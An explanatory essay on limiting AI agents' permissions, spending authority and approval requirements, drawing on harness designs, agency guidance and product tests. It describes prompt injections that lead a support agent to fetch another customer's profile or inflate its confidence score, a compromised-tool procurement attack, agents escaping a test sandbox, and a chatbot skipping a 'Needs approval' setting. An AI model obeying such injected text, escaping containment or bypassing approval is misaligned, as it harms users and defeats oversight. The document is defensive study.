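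Isolating an agent keeps its failures from spreading. The shop could run the agent in a sandbox with no connection to payroll or the warehouse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested layers of containment that restrict the program, its files, its network connections, its rate of calls and its budget. The paper says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have a fully automatic mode because its sandbox "guarantees bounded damage". That claim is too strong, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test sandbox in July through an unknown flaw.

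Finally, the shop can cap the number of calls and the running time. A cap stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed step, and it limits attacks that try to overload a system with work. With a limit of ten calls a minute, the stolen 15-minute key would allow 150 calls instead of 900. Caps on spending need to be handled separately, because a single call can spend a lot.

### Allow, ask or deny

The harness has to apply these limits whenever the model proposes a tool call. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source harness that does this with an explicit rule:

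D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

The arguments are the details the model fills in, such as a recipient's address. The state is the current condition of the run, including how much freedom the user has allowed. The policy is the set of rules the organisation has written or accepted.

Agentao goes through its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

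1. It denies anything on a list of actions that are always off limits.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool that can change something.
3. It applies prohibitions written for this particular run.
4. It applies the organisation's general rules, which can allow, ask or deny.
5. It applies the standard rules of the selected mode.
6. If no rule has matched, it asks when the tool's own settings require confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

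The prohibitions for a run come before the general rules so that a broad permission cannot override them.

Jin and colleagues illustrate their harness with a support agent much like the shop's. The agent has tools to look up customer profiles, search help articles, draft replies and send them. Suppose customer 2051 complains that the shop charged her twice. The shop's general rules allow the agent to look up profiles but require it to ask before sending a reply. For this run, the shop has also prohibited the agent from looking up anyone except customer 2051. The agent is in a mode that permits some changes, so the read-only check does not apply.

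The model first proposes to look up the profile of customer 2051. The lookup is not on the list of forbidden actions, and the prohibition for this run does not cover her. The call then matches the general rule on lookups, so the harness allows it.

But her complaint also contains a hidden instruction to fetch the profile of customer 3388. The model follows it and calls the same tool with that number. This call matches the prohibition set for this run, so the harness denies it before reaching the general rule that would have allowed it. The harness also tells the model not to try another route. The model could ignore this, but any later attempt would have to pass the same checks.

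The model then drafts an apology and proposes to send it. No rule prohibits this, but the general rule on replies requires an employee's approval, so the harness shows the draft to an employee, who accepts or refuses it. Deciding which actions should need approval is a separate and harder problem for an organisation.

The injection deceived the model, but the attacker did not get the data because the harness compared the requested number with the one on the ticket. A rule can lose this protection if it depends on what the model reports. In one version of Jin and colleagues' example, the agent may send a reply only if its confidence score is at least 0.9. The score is one of the arguments the model supplies, so an attacker could hide a line instructing the model to report 0.95, and the harness would send whatever the attacker wanted.

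The last of the six checks is also rather permissive. Agentao rejects tools it does not recognise, but if an administrator adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool may run without anyone's approval. A stricter harness would deny the call. The paper gives no measurements of how well the system works, and it acknowledges that the system depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does.

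### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a powerful program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by the programmer Norm Hardy about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The incident involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging information.

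One user told a compiler at Tymshare to write its output to the company's billing file, which was in the same directory as the compiler. The user was not allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the user and Tymshare and had no way to show which it was using. His solution was to replace file names with something like a pass, which identifies one file and permits the holder to write to it. To misdirect the compiler, the user would have needed a pass for the billing file, which he did not have.

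David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The programmers of Hardy's compiler knew which file belonged to whom, so the compiler could have used the right permission for each job. A model, by contrast, receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text together and may mix them up. The harness can still track whose request it is handling, as it did when it tied the shop's agent to customer 2051.

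### The procurement agent, step by step

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack in which a company's procurement agent with broad access acts as a confused deputy. Tighter permissions could have interrupted the attack at several points and would have prevented much of the later damage. The agent could check prices with read-only access to contracts, and the company could let it approve only invoices that match an existing order.

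The company reviews this access only once. If the access expired every three months, somebody would have to decide whether to renew it. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent and trust whatever it does. If the systems that receive agents' requests checked each one, a payment could not go through on the procurement agent's reputation alone.

An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, perhaps a currency converter. An approved list of versions might have kept out a tampered copy, but it would not help if the converter ran on its supplier's computers and the attacker had broken in there. Isolation would be better protection, because a converter with its own identity and no access to the agent's credentials could only return a result. The harness could also reject any result that is not a number, leaving no room for a hidden instruction.

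Read-only access would have stopped the attacker from altering contracts through the agent. The company could protect payments by issuing a new credential for each one, valid only for one invoice and one supplier. The attacker might still get a false invoice paid if he could create a matching order, so the agent that approves invoices should not have permission to create orders.

Giving the agent a separate identity would not have made the logs reveal the fraud, since the agent did approve the payments. Investigators need to know what prompted each tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, which would let investigators trace a payment to the converter's output. This record helps detect the fraud but does not prevent it.

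The agencies do not estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. Withholding write access to contracts would probably disrupt the agent's work the least, because the agent did not need that access.

### What researchers propose and companies sell

The shop and the procurement company can write rules for their own agents. An individual who uses a commercial agent has to work with the settings its maker provides, and people want different limits. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for a traveller who books through a small agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

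Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let permissions differ from user to user. Most existed only as research papers, and 12 of those had not yet been peer reviewed. They found three common aims. Twelve systems tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the user's request. Eleven expressed the rules in a mathematically precise form, and twelve enforced them deterministically. Some systems achieved two of these aims, but none fully achieved all three.

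Permissions in plain language are easy to write but can be ambiguous. If a user writes "don't share anything personal", either a model has to decide what counts as personal or the user has to spell it out. Michael and Roesner think a system could combine the three aims, since several came close, but nobody had yet demonstrated one. None of the 21 systems came with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

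The commercial products did better at letting people change their minds. Between late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex, and the chat and agent modes of OpenAI's ChatGPT. They gave each agent access to a test email account or a folder, assigned it simple tasks under each available setting, and then withdrew the access. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance.

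In agent mode, ChatGPT operates a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no permissions to set in this mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely, although chat mode required permission. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the old permissions, but an earlier session still had access to the folder the user had shared when it was reopened. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to remove that access permanently were through the operating system or by uninstalling the program.

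The most troubling result came from the Claude chatbot, which sometimes created email drafts without asking even when that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They concluded that a model was deciding whether the user needed to be asked, and that the user could not switch this off without blocking the tool or disconnecting it. An unsent draft does little harm, but a person who chooses "Needs approval" can reasonably expect the software to ask.

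Codex also offered review by a model. The setting was visible to users and off by default, and once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session. A model that reviews permissions can save people many interruptions, but it can make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents going too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

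The tests covered only five products from two companies, and Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' code. Anthropic and OpenAI may have changed these settings since. Still, the tests show that a button marked "Needs approval" is not necessarily the kind of barrier that David C recommends.

### The cost of narrow permissions

Tight permissions also block useful work. Huang and Zhou describe the central difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox in which an agent can still do its job. One proposed rule would reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The person who suggested it acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", The Record reported. For example, an assistant reading an invitation from a stranger would be unable to check its owner's calendar before answering.

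Exceptions make permissions more useful but harder to manage. At Tymshare, Hardy found that every new permission created security problems in safe programs and every new restriction broke working ones. When he last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors". The online shop could have the same problem. If customer 2051 paid for an order that her husband placed from his own account, the agent cannot look at his profile and an employee has to take over. The shop could add an exception for family members, but a fraudster could then claim to be one.

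Some limits are also hard to express in software. A support manager might want the agent to apologise without admitting legal liability, but the harness detects only a call to send text. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that existing systems mostly define permissions in technical units meant for developers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. For instance, an agent allowed to delete files in a project folder may delete the wrong one without breaking any rule.

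As with the "lethal trifecta", permissions that each look harmless can do harm together. For example, an agent whose job includes reading a salary list and posting in a company-wide channel might post a summary of the list there. Checking combinations in advance quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 25 tools has 300 possible pairs and 2,300 possible groups of three, even without considering the order of the calls or the data involved.

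Some of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed address this by labelling data and tools. An agent may send public data to a private tool, but not private data to a public one. The harness can then block the salary summary without a rule about salaries or that channel, because the label stays with the data. But labels can stop legitimate work. If the shop labels customers' addresses as private, its agent cannot ask an outside courier to find a missing parcel. The shop can make an exception for the courier, but it then has to restrict what the agent may write in the message, because the agent could also include a card number.

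## Authority to spend, contract and delegate

An agent's authority to bind a person or company is separate from its permission to use a system, because that authority determines which promises and payments the person or company has to honour. For example, an online shop that lets its agent write to a courier can control what data the agent sends, but the agent could still agree to pay for express delivery on every order for a year.

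Suppose a company lets an office manager's agent spend up to £2,000 a month with a furniture supplier, but the supplier's website accepts any order from the agent's account. The agent misreads a request for four desks and orders 40, for £12,000. The order goes through even though the agent had no authority to place it. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access from its actual authority, and to back written limits with technical ones.

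A supplier cannot see the internal limits a company sets on its AI agent. In English and American law, a deal can bind a company even if the person who made it only appeared to have authority, as long as the company's own conduct created that appearance. Courts developed this rule for human representatives, and an AI agent is not a legal person. But a company that gives an agent a working account has little ground to object when a supplier relies on the agent's orders. A limit that the supplier can check therefore protects the company better than one recorded only in the company's files.

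### Five bounds on delegated authority

A company can limit an agent's authority by amount, counterparty, purpose and duration, and can restrict whether the agent may delegate it. A limit on the amount has to cover totals as well as single orders, or the agent could spend £12,000 on 40 desks by placing ten orders of £1,200. The limit also has to cover future payments, because an agent that may spend £100 a month could otherwise rent a printer for £90 a month on a three-year contract and commit the company to £3,240.

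A limit on counterparties restricts whom the agent may deal with. It protects well against fraud, because a thief usually wants the money sent to himself. The company should approve bank accounts as well as names, since fraudsters often pretend to be a known supplier that has changed its bank.

Purpose is the hardest of the five for software to check, because an order of desks for the new office looks the same as an order of desks for somebody's home. The company can work around this by tying each purchase to a request that a person has approved. The software could then compare the quantities and reject an order for 40 desks if the approved request was for four.

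An agent's authority should also end when its job does. Short-lived credentials help, but a contract that the agent signs on its last day can bind the company for years. Finally, the company has to decide whether the agent may pass any of its authority to another agent, and the safest default is to forbid it.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine limits like these into a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

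- Semantic: the action does what the user asked for.
- Evidentiary: it rests on information that the organisation accepts, such as current prices.
- Procedural: the agent uses an approved method.
- Institutional: the organisation's rules give the agent authority for this action.

In symbols, the envelope D is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of actions available to the agent, and σ, ε, π and ι are the four conditions in the order above. The sign ∧ means "and", so an action must meet all four conditions to be inside the envelope.

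In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, but it can only reserve a fare and draft a message about it. A British company could set the same cap in pounds and also let its agent buy the ticket.

The meeting is in Edinburgh at two o'clock. The agent finds a flight in the same cabin that lands at noon and costs £140 more than the original flight. It checked the price two minutes ago in the company's booking tool, so it may buy the ticket. Another flight costs £80 more but lands at three, which fails the semantic condition. A third costs £180 more, but the price is 40 minutes old, and Armesto and Kolb's example requires airline data less than 15 minutes old. If the agent checks again and the increase is £230, it has to ask. A fourth flight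 costs £120 more on a reseller's website, which fails the procedural condition because the company allows only its own booking tool. A price cap alone would have let the agent buy any of the four at the prices it first saw.

Software can easily compare a fare with a cap, but it may need a model to judge whether a flight suits the traveller. For such cases, Armesto and Kolb propose letting the agent act only if the probability of meeting all four conditions is high enough, with a higher threshold for more serious actions. If each condition independently has a 97% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is about 89%. That may be enough to reserve a fare but not to buy a non-refundable ticket. If the model supplies the probability, though, a hidden instruction could inflate it, as with the confidence score in Jin and colleagues' harness.

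Some actions are acceptable on their own but not together. An organisation might let someone draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. The travel agent could rebook a trip six times at £190 more each time, keeping every change under the cap but adding £1,140 to the cost of the trip. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence of actions, which covers running totals and the separation of duties.

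Nobody has yet shown that the envelope works better than ordinary rules. Armesto and Kolb present their claims as hypotheses, and both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops systems of this kind. A good travel policy would already contain most of the conditions in the example. Writing them out for software mainly helps by revealing gaps. If nobody has decided whether the agent may change the cabin, the agent finds no answer and has to ask. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that this can take too much work, as it surely would for a £30 train ticket.

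### How payment schemes record consent

The company can check its own rules before the agent pays, but the airline and the bank need evidence of what the traveller agreed to. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence. It records consent in "mandates", digital documents signed with a cryptographic key. An intent mandate records what the user wants and any limits, and a cart mandate records the exact purchase and price. A payment mandate links these to the payment, so the bank can see that an agent was involved.

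If the traveller is at her desk, the agent can show her a flight and she can sign the cart mandate. If she wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight once the fare falls below £250, she signs an intent mandate in advance with that price limit and an expiry date. The signature lets others check that she agreed to these terms and that nobody has changed them since. A prompt injection might still get the agent to choose a bad flight for £249, but it could not raise the limit without her signing key. This protection fails if the agent can operate the device she signs on.

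OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published another scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the same month. The agent gives the merchant a token in place of the customer's card number. Each token has an allowance that sets a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. A thief who copied the token could not use it with another merchant or after it expired. The allowance limits amount, counterparty and duration directly, but it limits purpose only loosely, because the session identifies the goods and not the reason for buying them.

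Both schemes control the payment better than they control what the customer receives. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, write that AP2 caps the possible loss, but point out that it cannot check whether the seller did the work properly, hold the money until that is confirmed, or recover it afterwards. They work at Google DeepMind, so this is not criticism from a competitor. These gaps matter little for a flight, because airlines have their own refund rules, but they matter more if an agent hires another company's agent to translate a contract and the translation is wrong.

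### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the traveller's assistant passes her request to a travel company's agent, which then delegates the payment to a booking agent. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs for its part of the task. The booking agent needs to pay one airline, but it doesn't need to read the traveller's calendar. If criminals take over the booking agent, they get only its narrow permissions.

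Sometimes a sub-agent takes over the whole task and needs all of the first agent's rights for it, but it should never get more. Otherwise an agent could escape its limits by asking a less restricted agent to act for it. An agent also should not accept permission from another agent that has no authority to give it, as one did in the Hugging Face incident.

Limiting each sub-agent to the authority of the agent that created it does not limit their total spending. An assistant with a budget of £400 could create three sub-agents and give each of them £400, which would let them spend £1,200 together. To prevent this, the assistant has to divide its budget between them, or all three have to draw on a single balance.

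A sub-agent's authority should also expire no later than that of the agent that granted it. If the traveller cancels her trip, she wants a booking agent two steps away to stop looking for tickets. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to withdraw permissions along the whole chain as soon as an agent behaves suspiciously.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see long chains of delegation, and records help with this problem. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work it has handed on and send back a signed report with its own results. The traveller's assistant would then have evidence of the booking agent's work without inspecting it directly. Because that evidence depends on the quality of the travel company's checks, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify them. *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*,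 by the law firm Wiley, also advises organisations to make agents' actions traceable and attributable.

Tomašev and colleagues sketch a token that would enforce narrower permissions along a chain of agents. Each agent could add restrictions before passing the token on, for example by allowing the next agent only to read a single project folder. The token is still a proposal, although it builds on existing security designs. According to the paper, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to narrow access like this. A company that wants such limits today has to add them itself.

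Even if each agent has narrower rights than the last, a request can lose conditions as it is passed on. The traveller might ask for a cheap ticket that she can change later. If her assistant passes on only "cheap", the booking agent may buy one that she cannot change, and every agent will have stayed within its authority. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, but the booking agent would have no reason to find "cheap" ambiguous. It would need the traveller's original conditions along with the task.

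An agent that is allowed to delegate also needs to judge other agents well. It may be good at finding flights but bad at telling whether an unfamiliar booking service is trustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting which permissions an agent can grant and, if necessary, having an outside verifier approve the transfer of permissions.

### Agents and employees

Companies have long had to decide which employees may sign contracts and spend money. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest adapting those practices to agents. Companies would periodically test agents with significant authority, including under attack, to see whether the agents keep to restrictions and defer to human approval. If an agent exceeded its authority, the company could restrict its permissions, reconfigure or retrain it, suspend it or retire it.

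The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, dropped the term "synthetic employees" from its guidance in October. Its draft of 10 June had said that firms could consider adapting their HR controls to treat agents as such, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). PYMNTS described a stronger instruction, which it dated to July. The final guidance also strengthened the recommendations on agents, CNA reported.

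The lawyers are right that employers' existing rules are useful to copy. Many companies already set signing limits and stop the person who orders goods from also approving the payment. The comparison also discourages a company from denying responsibility for its agent's mistakes. Chandrasekhar and colleagues stress that giving work to an agent does not reduce the company's legal duties.

The Financial Stability Board is right that some of these rules depend on how people think. An employee with a £5,000 spending limit usually knows not to spend £4,990 on gift cards when a stranger asks her to by email. She also has a job and a reputation to lose. An agent may treat the limit as the only rule that matters, and suspending one copy does not deter the others. A company that rents its model from a supplier often cannot retrain it. The company can rewrite the agent's instructions, but the agent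 may misread the new ones too.

In practice, the two sides recommend similar controls. The lawyers want technical barriers as well as written policies. The June draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes banks that "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries in an inventory, much like a register of who may sign what. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* recommends treating agents as "workforce counterparts without treating them as employees", which involves much the same controls: identities, defined roles, narrow permissions and records.

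A company can reasonably apply an employee rule to an AI agent if the rule would still work on someone who did not understand it or fear the consequences of breaking it. Spending caps enforced by the bank meet this condition, unlike codes of conduct.

### Who answers for an unauthorised transaction

The company whose agent ordered 40 desks would first have to settle with the supplier. If it had given the agent a working account and paid for earlier orders, it would probably struggle to disown this one. It would have a better case if an order for 40 desks was so unusual for a small office that the supplier should have checked before accepting it.

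Courts have been reluctant to excuse companies that blame their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned false information, but the same argument would probably also fail if a company's software made an unauthorised purchase.

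In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a harder case, in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, the exchange whose systems had failed, cancelled the trades, and the court ruled that it had no right to cancel them. Since no person had made the trades, the judges asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for an agent built on a language model, because the developer cannot foresee most of what the agent will do.

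Payment mandates could affect who bears the loss. A supplier that received a mandate with a £2,000 limit could hardly claim it believed the agent was allowed to spend £12,000. The law is less settled for consumers. Many countries protect customers against payments they did not authorise, but a bank may argue that by giving her agent the means to pay, a customer authorised whatever it bought.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party in a chain answer to the one that gave it the work. The traveller would claim against her assistant's provider, which would claim against the travel company. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. But an agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance of liability is worth something only if the company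 behind it has agreed to pay.

Companies can set some of these limits in their contracts with agent suppliers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends an "authorized action profile", which sets out the agent's purpose, the systems and data it can access, and which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which are forbidden. The contract can also require transaction caps and logs that show whether the agent kept to its profile. The law firm advises buyers to confirm that an action outside the profile would breach the contract. The Financial Stability Board's June draft adds that banks should arrange for suppliers to give them timely information about controls the banks cannot operate themselves.

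A profile helps the buyer only when the agent goes beyond it. If the furniture buyer's profile allowed orders of up to £15,000, the 40 desks would fall within it and the company would probably bear the loss. A dispute could also arise if prompt injection caused the order, for example through a hidden line in an email. The agent's supplier could blame the company for letting the agent read strangers' emails, and the company could reply that the model should have ignored the line. Unless the contract covers this, they may have to go to court.

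Mayer Brown describes terms that buyers can ask for, but does not show that suppliers often agree to them. A large bank may be able to negotiate them, but a small firm that buys an agent on standard terms probably cannot, so it has more reason to set a low spending limit with its own bank.

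## Which actions must wait for a person

A spending limit blocks a payment outright, whereas an approval rule lets the agent prepare the payment but holds it until a person agrees. An approval rule keeps more of the agent's useful work, but every request takes up somebody's time, so the company has to decide which actions are worth an interruption.

### Impact, likelihood of error and reversibility

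The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact (the harm a wrong action would do), likelihood (the chance that the agent gets it wrong) and reversibility. IMDA's January 2026 framework uses the same measures but treats reversibility as part of impact, which makes sense because a reversible mistake usually does less harm.

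Suppose a small firm has an agent that helps with its accounts. The firm might rate four common actions like this:

| Action | Impact of an error | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Low, unless the file is confidential | Low | Nothing to undo, unless the contents leak | No approval |
| Sending an external email | Anything from trivial to serious | Moderate | None | Approval, except for routine messages |
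| Deleting records | High if the firm needs them | Low to moderate | Good with a backup, none without | Approval for permanent deletion |
| Making a large payment | High | Low | Poor, since the bank may not get the money back | Approval every time |

External email is the hardest of these to rate because software cannot easily distinguish a message confirming a delivery date from one accepting a supplier's new prices. The firm could let the agent send messages from a few fixed templates and hold everything else for a person to review. The firm can change the rating for deletion by keeping good backups, so that the agent can delete most records without asking.

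An agent can leak what it reads, so a firm can hold the agent's outgoing messages for a person to approve once it has opened a confidential file. This takes less work than approving every file the agent opens.

The likelihood of harm depends less on the action than on the agent's situation. IMDA's factors include how freely the agent chooses its own steps, how complex the task is and whether the agent has contact with outside systems. In an update first published in May, IMDA added the complexity of the whole system and whether an outside company provides or runs the agent. An email the agent writes from the firm's own price list is therefore safer than the same email written after the agent has read a stranger's web page. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. The firm could use this map to require approval only for emails that outside material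 might have influenced.

A high-impact action needs a person's approval even if an error is unlikely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without human approval. This rule is stricter than weighing impact against likelihood, but it is reasonable because few organisations can run enough trials to know how rare a disastrous error is.

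### Who decides when an agent must ask

The six agencies want the need for approval to be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system". An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether the action needs approval. A prompt injection that causes an agent to send a file could also cause it to decide that sending the file needs no approval. The Claude chatbot had a milder form of this problem when it created email drafts without asking, despite a "Needs approval" setting.

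But the agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. This leaves some of the judgement with the agent, because often only the agent can notice that a request is ambiguous. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice by letting the agent ask more often than the rules require, but never less often. IMDA similarly suggests that users could add their own limits to the organisation's, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

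As with other permissions, software should enforce the rule where possible. IMDA recommends this in a case study on OpenClaw and tells organisations to try some forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the controls stop them.

For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents instead of a person. High-stakes actions would need both a person's approval and agreement among the agents. Using agents for the moderate-stakes approvals means fewer interruptions for people, but the protection depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes. If two checking agents each miss 10% of bad requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same hidden instruction gets past both agents, the second check adds nothing. Agents built on the same model will probably share many weaknesses, so an organisation should not rely on the 1%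 figure.

IMDA also advises that a request for approval should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. The person can accept or refuse a simple action, such as opening a database, but for a complex plan it may be more productive to let her edit the plan before the agent starts. Somebody has to make sure that a short request still includes the facts that might lead her to refuse.

### The actions that published guidance singles out

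The agencies' examples come mostly from running computer systems: "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means sending data out of the organisation's network. They also want organisations to hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

IMDA suggests requiring human approval for a broader range of actions. These include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in medicine or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability. They also include irreversible actions, such as "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". IMDA also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and wherever users have set their own limits.

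IMDA probably does not intend for a person to approve every email and every payment, however small, though the category of irreversible actions would require this if read literally. IMDA says only that approval points "can include" these actions, and it also describes a looser arrangement, where an agent needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount. A company that adopts the list still has to choose that amount.

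Making unusual actions wait for a person helps because nobody can list every harmful action in advance. A company can have software compare each action with the agent's past ones and hold any that stand out. But this misses harmful actions that look normal. For example, a false invoice for the same amount as last month's genuine one would not stand out.

The Financial Stability Board bases oversight on whole uses of AI, such as paying suppliers or assessing credit. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls for "appropriate and effective human oversight" that reflects each use's materiality (roughly, how much it matters to the institution), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Neither the six agencies nor IMDA lists explainability among its criteria for approval, but it matters because a reviewer who cannot find out why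 an agent proposed a payment has little basis for refusing it.

In its consultation (FSB, 2026), the Financial Stability Board asked whether its draft guidance balanced the risks of AI in general against those of newer kinds such as agents. Its final guidance of 15 October tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also says that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's Greek report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that institutions are to define the specific conditions themselves, based on the risks of each application.

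Triggers let an organisation single out the actions that need a person's approval, which a risk rating for a whole use does not do. For example, an agent that pays suppliers reads invoices, writes emails and sends money. If a bank only rated the whole use as high-risk, it might make a person approve all three actions, or leave staff to guess which ones needed approval. With a trigger, the bank can let the agent read invoices freely and still hold payments until a person approves them.

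The agencies and IMDA give no figure for a large payment, and neither CNA nor InfoCom reports one from the Board. Leaving the figure out is sensible, since a €20,000 payment is routine for a bank and could ruin a café. But it also lets a firm set its triggers so high that they almost never apply and still claim to follow the guidance. A supervisor would need to see how often the triggers apply, and to which actions, to tell whether they have any effect. The Board's June draft called its practices a "menu", not an international standard, and let smaller institutions apply only the relevant ones.

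### How one company sorted its requests

IMDA's updated framework describes how Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, applied similar criteria to its own IT support. Dayos replaced its ticketing system with an agent that reads each request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before the launch, the company scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

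About 60% of the requests, including password resets and requests for access, went into the lowest tier. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help confirms it, with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

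Dayos says that retiring the old system cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year. The case study includes no error rates, so it cannot show whether the company put the boundaries in the right places.

Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and concludes that mistakes do no lasting damage, which looks doubtful. An administrator can withdraw access, but the wrong person may already have copied the files. Password resets have a similar weakness, because the person who confirms the reset may be an impostor, who could then read an employee's email for days before the next audit. Dayos may have other identity checks that the case study leaves out. But a company needs to ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

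An agent may change prices so often that nobody could approve each change. If a wrong price could do serious harm, it would be safer for the company to slow the agent down or restrict the range of prices it can set than to let it act alone.

### An invented example with 1,000 payments

The following figures are invented. An agent makes 1,000 payments a month. Of these, 980 average €150 and 20 average €20,000, for a total of €547,000. Errors lose 0.5% of the value of small and large payments alike, so the expected loss without review is €2,735 a month.

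Suppose a reviewer checks only the 20 large payments and catches 80% of the errors in them. The expected loss on those payments falls from €2,000 to €400. The expected loss on the small payments stays at €735, so the total falls from €2,735 to €1,135. Checking 2% of the payments therefore removes about 59% of the expected loss.

If she checked all 1,000 payments and still caught 80% of the errors, the loss would fall further, to €547. But if fatigue cut her catch rate to 40%, the loss would be €1,641, more than if she had checked only the large ones. She would have to catch at least 59% of the errors for checking everything to work better. This example doesn't show how well real reviewers perform under such a load.

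Her time costs money too. A review is worth its cost if

p × L × c > k

where p is the probability of an error, L is the loss it would cause, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches and k is the cost of one review. If a review takes three minutes and her time costs €30 an hour, k is €1.50. With p at 0.5% and c at 80%, she should check payments above €375. By this measure, checking the 980 small payments would cost €1,470 and save at most €588, even if she never got tired.

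The easier an action is to reverse, the lower L is. Suppose the agent also deletes records, with the same error rate, and a lost record costs €400 to recreate. A review then saves €1.60 on average, slightly more than it costs. If the company could restore the record from a backup for €4, a review would save less than two cents, and the company should let the agent delete the record without asking.

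The formula uses averages, which can hide rare disasters. If each large payment has a 0.5% chance of going entirely to the wrong account, the company loses at least one of them in about 10% of months without review, and in about 2% with it. A firm with only €15,000 in reserve should give those months much more weight than they get in the average, and might reasonably have two people check each large payment, even if the second check costs more than it saves on average.

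A company that uses the formula may also count only its own losses. When the AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, its user lost nothing. IMDA mentions actions that may create liability, which covers some harm to outsiders, but only where the law would make somebody pay for it. A fair value for L would include the stranger's loss, but the company has little incentive to estimate that loss generously.

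### Small actions that add up

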